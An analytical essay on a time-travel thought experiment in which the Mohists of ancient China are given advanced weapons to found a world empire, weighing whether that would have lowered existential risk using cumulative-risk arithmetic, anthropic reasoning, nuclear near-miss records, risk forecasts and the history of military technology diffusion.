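# Would a World Empire Built on a Technological Lead Have Lowered Existential Risk?

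## The proposed empire and the question it raises

An existential catastrophe is an event or regime that ends the human species or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe. People who study it disagree about whether a world government would lower it. Rival states push each other into arms races, and a world government would have no rivals to race against. But it could turn into a tyranny with no one outside to resist it. No world government has existed, so both sides argue from theory, the record of smaller empires, and sometimes thought experiments.

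In one thought experiment, a time traveller arrives in China around 400 BC and gives future weapons to the Mohists, a school of thinkers who judged policies by their consequences. The Mohists conquer their neighbours and eventually the rest of the world. Much later, when people learn to build nuclear weapons or engineer diseases, they live under a single government with a long tradition of worrying about the end of the world. Would humanity have had better odds in that world than in actual history?

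### The plan

The proposal began as an answer to a puzzle in an online discussion. The puzzle is how to do as much good as possible with a time machine that works once. The traveller can take modern technology and knowledge along, and any change starts a new timeline. The traveller has no magical powers, so someone who wants to prevent the invention of farming, for example, needs a workable plan.

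Existential risk makes the puzzle hard. The science that cures diseases also leads to weapons, so the obvious plan of carrying as much science as possible as far back in time as possible may only bring the most dangerous inventions sooner. Even averting a famine or a great war could have this effect if it speeds up progress.

The Mohist plan is meant to get around the difficulty by giving the knowledge to a chosen group. The Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, lived in the Warring States period, when several kingdoms fought for control of China until Qin conquered the rest in 221 BC. They had a disciplined organisation whose leaders chose their own successors, and they worked on logic, engineering and the defence of besieged cities, often on behalf of weaker states. Their ethics was an early form of consequentialism, the view that acts and policies are right or wrong according to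 their outcomes.

Before leaving, the traveller learns the old Chinese languages and a good deal of Chinese history and philosophy. The traveller brings 100 to 300 pages of the best philosophy of the twenty-first century and designs for weapons that could make even a small state dominant, such as gunpowder and the giant repeating crossbows of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). The traveller might also bring some agricultural advances and some theory of organisation and logistics for holding a large empire together, though the proposer thought the Mohists might work out that theory themselves.

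The traveller then finds the local Mohists, teaches them, and helps them pick a state that will listen to them, because a stronger state would crush them if they had no state behind them. They slowly change its government from within while it wins more and more wars. The intended result is a broadly consequentialist world government that expands outwards from China. Its officials would know the arguments for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. They would also know about existential risk and the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, having made itself safe, works out what it values before doing anything irreversible.

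### The objection and the reply

The first respondent was enthusiastic but warned that the government could become totalitarian and start to excuse itself by saying that the ends justify the means. To prevent this, the respondent suggested also bringing accounts of how communism went wrong and perhaps an economics textbook.

A more sceptical participant doubted that the plan would help even if the Mohists did found a worldwide empire. Technology would then advance much faster than it did in our history, while the quality of government and research on keeping artificial intelligence safe might be no better than ours. The traveller would not have brought democracy or any other clearly superior form of government. The critic called the result "just another empire", one that might last a few thousand years with a lot of luck.

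The critic's worry depended on how much technology the plan would bring forward. If progress ran at roughly its historical pace, or only a little faster, the main effect would be to spread consequentialist ideas across the whole world, which the critic thought sounded good. But conquest requires technology that rivals lack and cannot soon copy, and the critic guessed that the traveller would have to bring the Mohists to about the level of the industrial revolution. The critic considered that a bad gamble, because it would risk two thousand years of human life on the hope that a Mohist empire would be saner and more stable when dangerous inventions arrived.

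That guess goes well beyond what the proposer had listed. Gunpowder and large crossbows are far less advanced than steam engines, and pre-industrial weapons might bring the dangerous inventions forward by much less than two thousand years. They might also not be enough to conquer the world. The plan needs enough technology for the conquest, but not so much that the danger arrives long before the empire can handle it. Neither participant tried to say how much that is or whether such an amount exists.

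The proposer replied by asking how our history compares with the other courses history could have taken, and suggested treating it as about average unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The proposer then listed traits of the empire's culture to compare with that baseline. It would be consequentialist and longtermist. It would have one government, which would reduce the pressure on rivals to neglect safety in order to be first. It would accept violations of privacy for the greater good, which presumably means that the state could watch for people building dangerous things. It would tend to reflect at length and weigh trade-offs carefully. Its ancient, revered texts would describe the end of the world as a real danger and a bad thing, with particular scenarios such as intelligent golems and widespread disease.

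The proposer predicted that a society with these traits might spend whole percentage points of its economy on reducing existential risk. Its bureaucracies might be willing to delay dangerous technologies, and its best scholars might take seriously differential technological progress, which means developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. The proposer roughly estimated that the plan would improve humanity's chances by "multiple percentage points" if it succeeded on a scale large enough to change the course of technology, and added that even one point would justify giving up two thousand years of life near subsistence.

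The critic conceded, apart from some remaining moral uncertainty, and explained that the original objection had leaned too heavily on minimising the downside.

This concession is limited. The critic had doubted both that the empire would govern better and that the gamble was worth the lost centuries. The proposer's argument about the size of the future addresses only the second doubt. In reply to the first, the proposer described the culture the empire is supposed to have, but describing an intended outcome can't show that it would happen. The figure of several percentage points is also a judgement the proposer didn't derive from anything, and someone who expected the traits to fade within a few generations would have no reason to share it.

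The critic had also entered the puzzle with a nearly opposite plan. It would carry back as little modern technology as possible, and disguise what it did carry, with antibiotics as the main exception. Well-written pamphlets, delivered to America's founders around the start of the revolutionary war, would argue for a constitution with approval voting, in which a voter can support several candidates at once, so that the country would not settle into two hostile parties. The critic hopes that other democracies would copy the better design and that saner politics would later handle dangerous technology better. The plan would also send back the theory of computation and formal logic to give research on AI safety an early start. Still, it tries to improve government while leaving the pace of invention mostly alone, whereas the Mohist plan must speed up military technology before it can establish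 its government.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and what counts as one government

The definition of existential catastrophe covers some dystopias as well as extinction. A regime that keeps everyone alive but permanently closes off most of what people could have achieved or enjoyed is an existential catastrophe. The loss has to be permanent, so an empire that oppresses the world for five centuries and then falls has done enormous harm but has not caused an existential catastrophe if humanity recovers. The same is true of a war that kills most people but leaves survivors who rebuild. It is therefore not enough to show that the Mohist empire would prevent wars of extinction, since the empire could itself be an existential catastrophe. This is roughly what the first respondent feared about totalitarianism.

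*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but it doesn't need an emperor or even a government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, if it is detailed enough to coordinate what a whole world does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, and they can be good, bad or neutral.

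These two powers are a demanding standard for an ancient state. An empire that had conquered all of China would still have had nomads to its north, independent states in India and around the Mediterranean, and peoples in the Americas it didn't know about. Even an empire that nominally ruled all of them would fall short if a distant governor could raise an army and break away. The proposer wanted a world government, but the benefits claimed for it, especially the end of racing between rivals, require something close to a singleton when the dangerous technologies arrive. A shared Mohist culture might partly serve as one after the central government had weakened, if it worked like Bostrom's self-enforcing code. That would take much more than general agreement that consequences matter, because people who agree on that can still go to war over which consequences to expect.

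### The comparison

Existential risk can refer to the danger in a single year or to the danger over the whole future, and the second is the one at issue here. Cumulative risk is the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens. If r₁ is the risk in the first year, r₂ the risk in the second year given survival through the first, and so on, then

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

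A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk stays at any fixed level above zero forever, the cumulative risk approaches 100%. Comparing two courses of history by their cumulative risk is therefore informative only if the yearly risk in at least one of them eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to keep the cumulative risk below 100%.

Cumulative risk also doesn't depend on when a catastrophe happens, so one in AD 500 counts as much as one in AD 3000. The fear that the empire would hasten catastrophe therefore contains two claims. The first is that the same disaster would come earlier, which would deprive people of centuries of life but leave cumulative risk unchanged. The second is that disaster would become more likely, perhaps because dangerous inventions would reach a society less prepared for them, and only this claim counts against the empire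 when the measure is risk.

The comparison is then between the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens with the empire in place and the same probability for the actual trajectory, meaning history as it happened, with its many competing states, and its continuation from today. Both probabilities have to be counted from 400 BC, because counting from today leaves out risks that humanity has already survived, such as those of the decades since the invention of nuclear weapons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the nuclear age up to now carried a 10% chance of existential catastrophe and that the future carries 20%. The actual trajectory then has a risk of 20% counted from today but 28% counted from 400 BC, since the chance of surviving both periods is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. An empire with a total risk of 25% would look worse than the actual trajectory on the first count and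 better on the second.

A real time traveller would have some reason to use the first count, because the traveller knows that the old timeline reached the twenty-first century and would be giving up that success. Another participant in the discussion argued this way, not trusting humanity to get through the invention of nuclear weapons a second time, and preferred to go back no more than a few decades. But that reasoning is an argument against any change to the distant past, however wise, so it doesn't help answer whether a unified world handles danger better than a divided one. Answering that question requires comparing the two histories from the same starting point.

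### Success and attempt

The claim of several percentage points was conditional on success, but the participants meant somewhat different things by success. The critic imagined a worldwide empire. The proposer required only enough success to change the course of technology. A Mohist China that industrialised early but never conquered Europe would meet that condition, but it would also combine faster technological progress with continuing rivalry between states, which is close to what the critic feared.

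It's cleaner to count the plan as a success if the Mohists come to rule the whole world under a broadly consequentialist government, and to count whatever happens afterwards, including civil war or a descent into tyranny, as part of the empire's risk. If success also required the empire to stay wise and united for two thousand years, the risk given success would be very low, but only because those later failures would lower the probability of success instead.

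Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds. The attempt lowers existential risk if

q × (risk on the actual trajectory − risk under the empire) > (1 − q) × (risk after a failed attempt − risk on the actual trajectory).

If success would lower the risk by five percentage points, in line with the proposer's claim, and the chance of success is one in ten, the expected gain from success is half a percentage point. The attempt then does more harm than good if failure raises the risk by more than about 0.56 points, even though the empire itself would have been safer. Failure could well raise the risk, since the Mohists might lose the war after their enemies had captured the gunpowder and learned to make it, which would leave the old rivalries in place with better weapons. Bostrom similarly warns that creating a singleton by force can be costly and risky when the opponents have significant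 power.

So someone can believe that the empire would have been safer than our history and also that nobody should have tried to found it. The value of q depends on the conquest, particularly on whether a state with a lead in weapons can use it to gain rule over the whole world before rivals copy the weapons. The risk under the empire depends on how earlier technology affects the danger, what a single authority can prevent that competing states can't, and what the world loses when no second state can correct the first one's mistakes.

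To be of use against nuclear weapons, the empire would also have to stay united and concerned about consequences until they arrived. In our history, the first ones came more than 2,300 years after 400 BC. The faster progress that the critic objected to would shorten the time the empire had to survive.

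## How risky the actual trajectory is

Whether the empire would have been safer than our history depends partly on how dangerous our history is. The proposer didn't estimate this and by default placed our history at about the 50th percentile of possible histories for handling existential risk.

### The 50th percentile

If we had no idea how risky our history was compared with other possible histories, then by the principle of indifference we would have no more reason to put it in the safer half than in the more dangerous half. The natural default would be to guess that it falls in the middle. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats our history as an unusual success that nobody should gamble with.

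But a percentile only ranks histories by safety, without measuring how much risk the middle one carries or how much safer the better ones are. If the history at the 50th percentile carries a 10% risk and the one at the 80th carries 9%, moving from the first to the second lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The proposer's claim of a reduction of several points requires histories to differ a lot in risk, and indifference gives no reason to think that they do.

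The middle rank can also mislead about the level of risk. If five equally likely histories have risks of 5%, 10%, 15%, 60% and 90%, the middle one has a risk of 15%. But someone who doesn't know which of the five they live in should put the probability of catastrophe at the average, 36%.

The most serious weakness is the choice of histories to rank. If the list includes every course events could have taken since 400 BC, many may never have reached an industrial revolution, and ours could rank near the bottom because it built nuclear weapons and they didn't. If the list includes only histories that reach nuclear weapons, ours may rank much higher. Everyone agrees that a die has six faces to be indifferent between, but nobody has a list of possible histories or a rule for weighting them.

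Indifference is also a starting point only for someone with no evidence, and we have some. We know that nuclear weapons came under the control of rival states, and that humanity has survived them for eighty-one years.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Those years may be poor evidence that the danger was modest, because nobody can find a disaster in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) warns against this kind of inference about natural disasters such as supervolcanic eruptions.

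Take 1,000 planets like Earth. In some period each has a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and an eruption spares the inhabitants of only one planet in ten. Eruptions then strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. People are alive on 550 planets at the end, and only 50 of those, about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it,

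share of surviving planets that have had the disaster = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The true chance P is (1 − P + PQ) / Q times this share, a factor that grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow. They also say that statistics on the deep past generally make it difficult to learn about human-made dangers, but other people have applied the same reasoning to the Cold War, arguing that however likely a war of extinction was, anyone alive afterwards would find that it hadn't happened.

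Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake. The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors will tend to find if the true chance is 50%. But we know what we found and want to know the true chance, so we also have to ask how likely it was that anyone would survive to look.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of an eruption on a planet in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and that nine in ten eruptions are fatal. The planet's inhabitants look back over eleven periods and find one eruption.

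- Life lasts eleven periods on about 39% of the safer planets but on only 0.14% of the dangerous ones. Being alive therefore favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1.
- Among planets where life has lasted, exactly one eruption turns up on 39% of the dangerous planets and 10% of the safer ones. This favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, and it is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasise.

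Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Someone who ignored the deaths and treated eruptions as tosses of a biased coin would get exactly the same odds. Thomas thinks believers in the shadow consider the second piece of evidence but neglect the first.

Thomas compares this with a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it helped. But if the researcher picks ten young people at random to follow the diet and all of them reach 100, that is strong evidence for it. Thomas imagines a Martian to decide which case is more like ours. The Martian has watched the Earth, and its own existence never depended on the Earth's eruptions, so it can treat our long survival as evidence of low risk. A human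 who knows the same facts has essentially the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion. Thomas admits that the full analysis depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if they might also learn something from discovering who they are.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an online essay, supposes that the Cold War carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, with equal probability beforehand. The chance of survival is 1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so being alive after the Cold War favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. Both of the main rules for reasoning about one's place among observers lead to this result. Under one rule, people reason as if they were a random observer in their world, and under the other, they first give extra weight to worlds with more observers. The two rules start from different probabilities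 of high risk, 50% and 43.6%, but both give 1.1% after survival.

These odds are lopsided because the alternative is extreme. If we compared a risk of 10% with a risk of 30%, survival would favour the lower one by only 9 to 7. Surviving the Cold War is good evidence that catastrophe wasn't nearly certain, but very weak evidence about whether the risk was small or moderate.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an undergraduate's essay, defends the shadow for nuclear war by assuming that many parallel worlds exist. It supposes for the sake of argument that a nuclear catastrophe had a 95% chance of happening by 2020 and would kill 95% of the population. Only one world in twenty would then escape, but those worlds would hold about half of the people alive, so nobody should be surprised to live in one. That is correct, but if the risk had been 10%, about 99% of people would live in a world that escaped. Even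 on the essay's own assumptions, then, living in one favours the lower risk by about two to one. Thomas's way of updating would make it 18 to 1.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, so we should rank our history as slightly safer than the median history that builds nuclear weapons, because safer histories are more likely to last this long. The proposer considered ranking our history above average because it had survived, but rejected this reason because there seemed to have been no extinction-level near misses.

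### Near misses for war and for extinction

Looking for near misses makes some sense, because the shadow fully hides only disasters that leave no survivors. If disasters come in all sizes, some should have killed nearly everyone, and the survivors' descendants could find the traces. Ćirković and colleagues name one candidate, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which conceivably left only about 1,000 people alive. But it happened long before 400 BC, so both histories include it. Also, smaller disasters may not precede one caused by a new technology.

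*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which states came close to using nuclear weapons. Three date from October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1979 American warning staff mistook an exercise tape for a real attack, and seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In 1995 a research rocket alarmed Russia. The last two incidents are crises between India and Pakistan.

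Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* describes one such case from the Cuban missile crisis, in which most of the crew of a trapped Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but the officer Vasili Arkhipov refused.

It is harder to say how close these incidents came to disaster. Chatham House (2022), which published the list, acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss and whether particular cases qualify. An alarm that officers recognise as false within minutes might show that the safeguards work. Bennett's chapter on using case studies to assess nuclear risk separates twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them from thirteen in which a weapon came close to detonating by accident or without authorisation.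 The distinction matters because an accidental detonation on the owner's territory would be a disaster but might not start a war.

Each of these incidents came much closer to causing nuclear use than extinction. For an existential catastrophe, an incident would have had to start a large war, and the war would have had to kill everyone or leave survivors who never recovered. If each of the thirteen incidents had a 5% chance of starting a large war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 49%. If a large war had a 2% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the thirteen incidents together would have carried an existential risk of about 1%. Both probabilities are invented, but the example shows that someone can think the world was very lucky to avoid nuclear war and still put the existential risk of those decades quite low.

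Nobody has much evidence about the second input. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* leaves open whether a global nuclear war would cause extinction. Even the 95% death toll it assumes would leave about 400 million of today's eight billion people alive. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors could rebuild and what kind of societies they would build.

A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, which also weakens the appeal to an anthropic shadow. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with the observation that if nuclear wars were likely and people usually rebuilt after them, most people would live after such a war and could find evidence of it. We find no such evidence, and a shadow can't fully explain its absence, though it might explain why we see no past extinction.

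The proposer was roughly right that our recorded history contains no known near miss for extinction. But extinction isn't the only kind of existential catastrophe, and the nuclear incidents suggest that rival states handled a dangerous technology badly. Conceding this would have done little harm to the proposer's case, because if the nuclear age was more dangerous than its outcome suggests, our history since 400 BC carried more risk, and the empire could be less safe and still improve on it.

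### Estimates for this century

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, a figure he repeats in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*. He also gives a personal estimate for each of the main dangers. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warns that the numbers are neither precise nor completely objective and are meant to give the right order of magnitude. He attributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century to wars between great powers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, and this estimate bears directly on a world without rival powers.

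*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Over four months and four stages in 2022, the participants had incentives to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of a global catastrophe at 20%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%.

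*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on these results, treats Ord's figure as a 16% chance of extinction, sixteen times the superforecasters' number. This comparison overstates the disagreement, because Ord's figure also includes outcomes in which people survive. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters', and a difference in definitions can't explain that gap because both groups answered the same question. A record of good short-range predictions may not carry over to events that have never happened, and it's hard to reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. Experts on a danger may have chosen their field because they were already worried about it.

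All these numbers are getting old. The tournament's participants considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the doomsday argument to put the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% over a century. The argument infers how many people will ever live from how many have lived already. If humanity will total either a billion or a trillion people, someone among the first billion has reason to favour the smaller total, because being in any particular early place is a thousand times more likely if the total is a billion. In this simple case, giving extra weight to worlds with more observers exactly cancels the effect, but *Apocalypse Now?* argues that such weighting doesn't avoid the pessimistic conclusion once we consider how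 observers are spread through the universe. The 18% figure is close to Ord's one in six but doesn't confirm it, since the argument uses no information about weapons, diseases or governments. It also can't help us compare the two histories, because a Mohist official with the same number of predecessors could make the same calculation.

The level of risk limits how much good the empire could do. If the superforecasters are right, a perfectly safe government would lower the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point. The proposer's "multiple percentage points" would then have to come from catastrophes other than extinction, from later centuries, or from dangers already past. If the risk is closer to Ord's estimate, the empire could lower it by several points this century alone.

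### Counting from 400 BC and from today

All these estimates start from the present, so they leave out the risk from 1945 to 2026, which a comparison starting in 400 BC has to include. That risk counts even though humanity survived it, just as someone who survives a round of Russian roulette still took a one in six chance of dying.

Survival can change our estimate of that chance. If we didn't know whether the revolver held one bullet or five, surviving the round would favour one bullet by 5 to 1. The right figure for the nuclear age is therefore our best estimate of its risk after taking survival into account, which will usually be lower than we would have guessed in 1945 but still above zero.

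To see how much the starting point matters, we can use Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years and ignore later centuries. We also suppose that the empire would face the same two periods, its own nuclear age and the century after it, with a risk one fifth lower in each. That reduction is purely an assumption.

| Existential risk of 1945–2026 | Actual trajectory, from today | Actual trajectory, from 400 BC | Empire, from 400 BC |
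|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 14.0% |
| 5% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 27.2% |

If both counts start in 400 BC, the empire is safer than our history in every row. But the traveller who leaves from today gives up a world that faces only the remaining 16.7% risk. If the nuclear age carried a 1% risk, founding the empire would still lower the total. At about 5% the advantage disappears, and at 20% the traveller would exchange a 16.7% risk for a 27.2% risk, even though the empire handles every danger better than we do.

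If the nuclear age was very dangerous, the empire therefore looks better as an alternative history but worse as a plan for someone living after 2026. If the existential risk of those decades was only about 1%, as the invented figures for the thirteen incidents imply, the starting point hardly matters.

Our survival of the Cold War is also some evidence about how safe the empire would have been. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* suggests that the risk of a cold war could depend on how people naturally behave in conflict and on the social systems of the powers involved. If humanity survived because people generally hesitate to start a nuclear war, the empire's officers would probably hesitate too, and its own nuclear age would be safer than we might have feared. If humanity survived because of particular institutions in Washington and Moscow, the empire would have to develop equally good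 ones.

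## How a technological lead becomes a world empire

Before the empire could develop institutions for a nuclear age, the Mohists would have to conquer the world. They condemned aggressive war, so they would first have to accept the idea of conquest. They would then need to turn the traveller's designs into working weapons, win wars before their enemies copied those weapons, stay ahead until the conquest was complete, and govern provinces that took messengers months to reach.

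### From a recipe to an army

The traveller could save the Mohists several centuries of trial and error with gunpowder by giving them the right proportions and a drawing of a barrel. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while looking for medicines, and the earliest known written formula for military use dates from 1044. Early powders contained only about 50% saltpetre, the ingredient that supplies oxygen, so they burned fiercely but didn't explode. The best mixture is 75% saltpetre, 15% charcoal and 10% sulphur. Andrade (2022), in *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China*, describes how twelfth-century soldiers fought with fire lances, tubes of powder on poles that shot out flames. They gradually found that stones and spikes packed into the tube did more damage than the fire. This led to the true gun, in which the ball fits the barrel so closely that little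 gas escapes.

They would still need an army that could use the guns. Early guns were slow to load, so soldiers fired in ranks, with one rank shooting while the others reloaded. Only constant drill kept them in order in front of an enemy. By 1380 the Ming probably had between 130,000 and 180,000 gunners, while European armies didn't use guns in large numbers on the battlefield until the fifteenth century. Andrade thinks China was probably earlier because it had large standing armies that could drill. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* claims more generally that warfare changes dramatically when technologies combine with new concepts, methods and organisation. The theory of organisation that the proposer was willing to leave to the Mohists may therefore be as important as the weapons.

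Chinese city walls are another difficulty. European castle walls were usually 1.5 to 3 metres thick and made of stone, which cannon could shatter. Chinese walls were generally 10 to 20 metres thick at the base, with a core of tamped earth that absorbed the shot. Andrade reports that British officers who saw Beijing's outer walls in 1860 doubted that even their artillery could break them. Builders in the Warring States already used tamped earth, and the Mohists were experts in defending cities. Gunpowder might therefore protect their host state and help it win battles in open country without enabling it to capture rival capitals. Several of gunpowder's early successes were defensive. At De'an in 1132, for example, defenders with about twenty fire lances helped drive back an army with siege towers.

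The Mohists could take cities in other ways. In 225 BC the Qin army captured Daliang, the capital of Wei, by diverting a river against its walls. But Qin had no help from a time traveller, so it is hard to say how much the traveller's weapons would add.

### How quickly rivals copy

In 1126 the Song dynasty used gunpowder bombs to defend its capital, Kaifeng, against the Jin. The Jin withdrew with a ransom, but returned within a year with bombs made by captured Song craftsmen and took the city. In 1073 the Song government had tried to protect its advantage by banning the sale of saltpetre and sulphur across its northern border. The Ming later treated gunpowder as a state secret, but in the 1370s a Korean, Ch'oe Musŏn, bribed a Chinese merchant to get the formula.

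Technology takes longer to copy over greater distances. Europeans began to use guns on a significant scale around the 1320s, about fifty years after the first firm evidence of guns in East Asia. Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* (2020) says that guns spread through Asia in the wake of the Mongol conquests, and that the first known European picture of a cannon dates from 1326.

The Mohists would need to expand their border faster than knowledge of their weapons spread. Guns spread roughly 8,000 kilometres from China to Europe in those fifty years, or 160 kilometres a year. The Mongols advanced about 6,000 kilometres in the 35 years between unifying the steppe in 1206 and invading Hungary in 1241, or 170 kilometres a year. Both figures are crude, and guns may have begun spreading earlier than the surviving evidence shows. The figures suggest that a very mobile army can roughly keep pace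 with the spread of a new weapon. But a conquering army also spreads the weapon, because soldiers desert and enemies capture equipment.

The Mongols also show that a technological lead is neither necessary for a huge conquest nor enough to prevent one. The Song had used gunpowder weapons for much longer than the Mongols, but still lost their last territory to them in 1279.

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had, at intervals of a century, over almost ten thousand years. Technologies spread "on the time scale of centuries" among societies in regular contact. Cavalry, for example, took several centuries to spread from the steppe to the farming societies south of it. Once a weapon gave one state an advantage, its neighbours had to adopt it or risk destruction.

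The level of military technology rose with world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the presence of iron and cavalry. A state's own population, territory and sophistication of government had no detectable effect. This is a problem for the Mohists, because size and good government alone wouldn't keep their empire ahead. Its lead would depend on what the traveller had brought. However, none of the 373 societies had a list of future inventions, as the Mohists would. Data recorded once a century also can't show a lead of thirty years, which might be enough to conquer a neighbour.

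### Releasing weapons in sequence

One participant in the original discussion suggested a way to make the lead last. The traveller would first teach the Mohists to fight on horseback, then better blacksmithing once others had copied the cavalry, and gunpowder once others had copied the blacksmithing. If the Mohists were sensible enough, the traveller could teach them everything at once and let them decide when to use each technique.

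Suppose the traveller brings n weapons and rivals need L years to copy each one. If the Mohists release the weapons one after another, they keep their superiority for at most n × L years.

| Historical case | Time rivals took to copy | Superiority from three such weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs at Kaifeng | about 1 year | about 3 years |
| The atomic bomb | about 4 years | about 12 years |
| Guns reaching Europe | about 50 years | about 150 years |

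Qin conquered its six remaining rivals in nine years, from 230 to 221 BC, but only after growing stronger for more than a century. The Mongols defeated the Song 73 years after unifying the steppe, and even then they ruled only about a sixth of the world's land. Three weapons might therefore be enough to conquer China, but they would be enough to conquer the whole world only if rivals were slow to copy them.

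The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because a conquered neighbour is no longer a rival, and the next state may never have faced the first weapon. But it also assumes that each weapon is decisive while it lasts, and the first, cavalry, might not be. The state of Zhao adopted mounted archery from the nomads in 307 BC, so the traveller would bring cavalry to China less than a century early, and the nomads to the north would still ride better. The Mohists would also have to keep gunpowder secret for generations after the traveller's death, but a government about to lose a war would be strongly tempted to use it early.

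Some technologies are harder to copy than a bomb. *Engines of Power* (2021) argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread slowly because they require further inventions, new skills and changes in organisation. Computers and hearing aids contained semiconductors within a decade of the transistor's introduction, but the telecommunications industry, whose needs had largely inspired their development, took much longer to adopt them. An industrial economy would therefore be a more durable advantage than any recipe, which supports the critic's guess that the Mohists would need something close to the industrial revolution. But it would also bring dangerous inventions closer, and the Mohists would have to go through the same slow changes themselves to build it.

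### Oceans and distant provinces

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can dominate the world because of the "stopping power of water": it is very hard to send armies across oceans to fight a great power. He points out that the United States didn't try to conquer territory in Europe or Northeast Asia during the twentieth century, and that the English Channel makes it virtually impossible for Britain to conquer and control all of Europe. According to *Offensive Realism*, a review of the book in the magazine *America*, he believes that all states want global hegemony but that water limits them to dominating their own region.

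In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) think he is far too pessimistic. They accept that the British Empire, which came closest to global hegemony, couldn't impose its will on distant major powers. But they argue that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, space-based equipment and cyberattacks now let states use force at much greater distances, and that oceans will be even weaker barriers.

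This reply is reasonable for a future world government, but the Mohists would have none of these things, so it leaves Mearsheimer's point largely unanswered for their period. The Mongols had conquered much of Eurasia when they attacked Japan in 1274 and 1281, and both invasions failed after storms struck the fleets.

Still, an ocean is a much weaker defence for people who are far behind in technology. Spain overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521 with a small force of its own, helped by tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic. A Mohist fleet might have similar advantages in the Americas. Mearsheimer's argument is strongest where people learn about the empire's weapons before its soldiers arrive, as could easily happen in Japan or Britain. The Mohists would also have some time, since an undiscovered continent wouldn't threaten anyone's survival until its people could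 build very dangerous weapons.

Once the empire has conquered a territory, its technological lead no longer helps much in holding it. To control a province months away from the capital, the empire must station soldiers there with its best weapons. If their commander rebels, he has the same guns as the government and a much shorter supply line. The empire could keep the gunpowder workshops near the capital, but then the garrisons would be weak whenever supplies were late.

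### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical test of the plan lasted from July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. The United States had a larger lead in destructive power than any state before it, and the world's biggest economy, but it didn't found a world government by force or by agreement.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Spies helped the Soviet Union build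 one sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Jebari and Adler cite James Burnham, an American political theorist who argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with an absolute monopoly on them. Burnham wanted the United States to lead this empire. Neither outcome has occurred so far.

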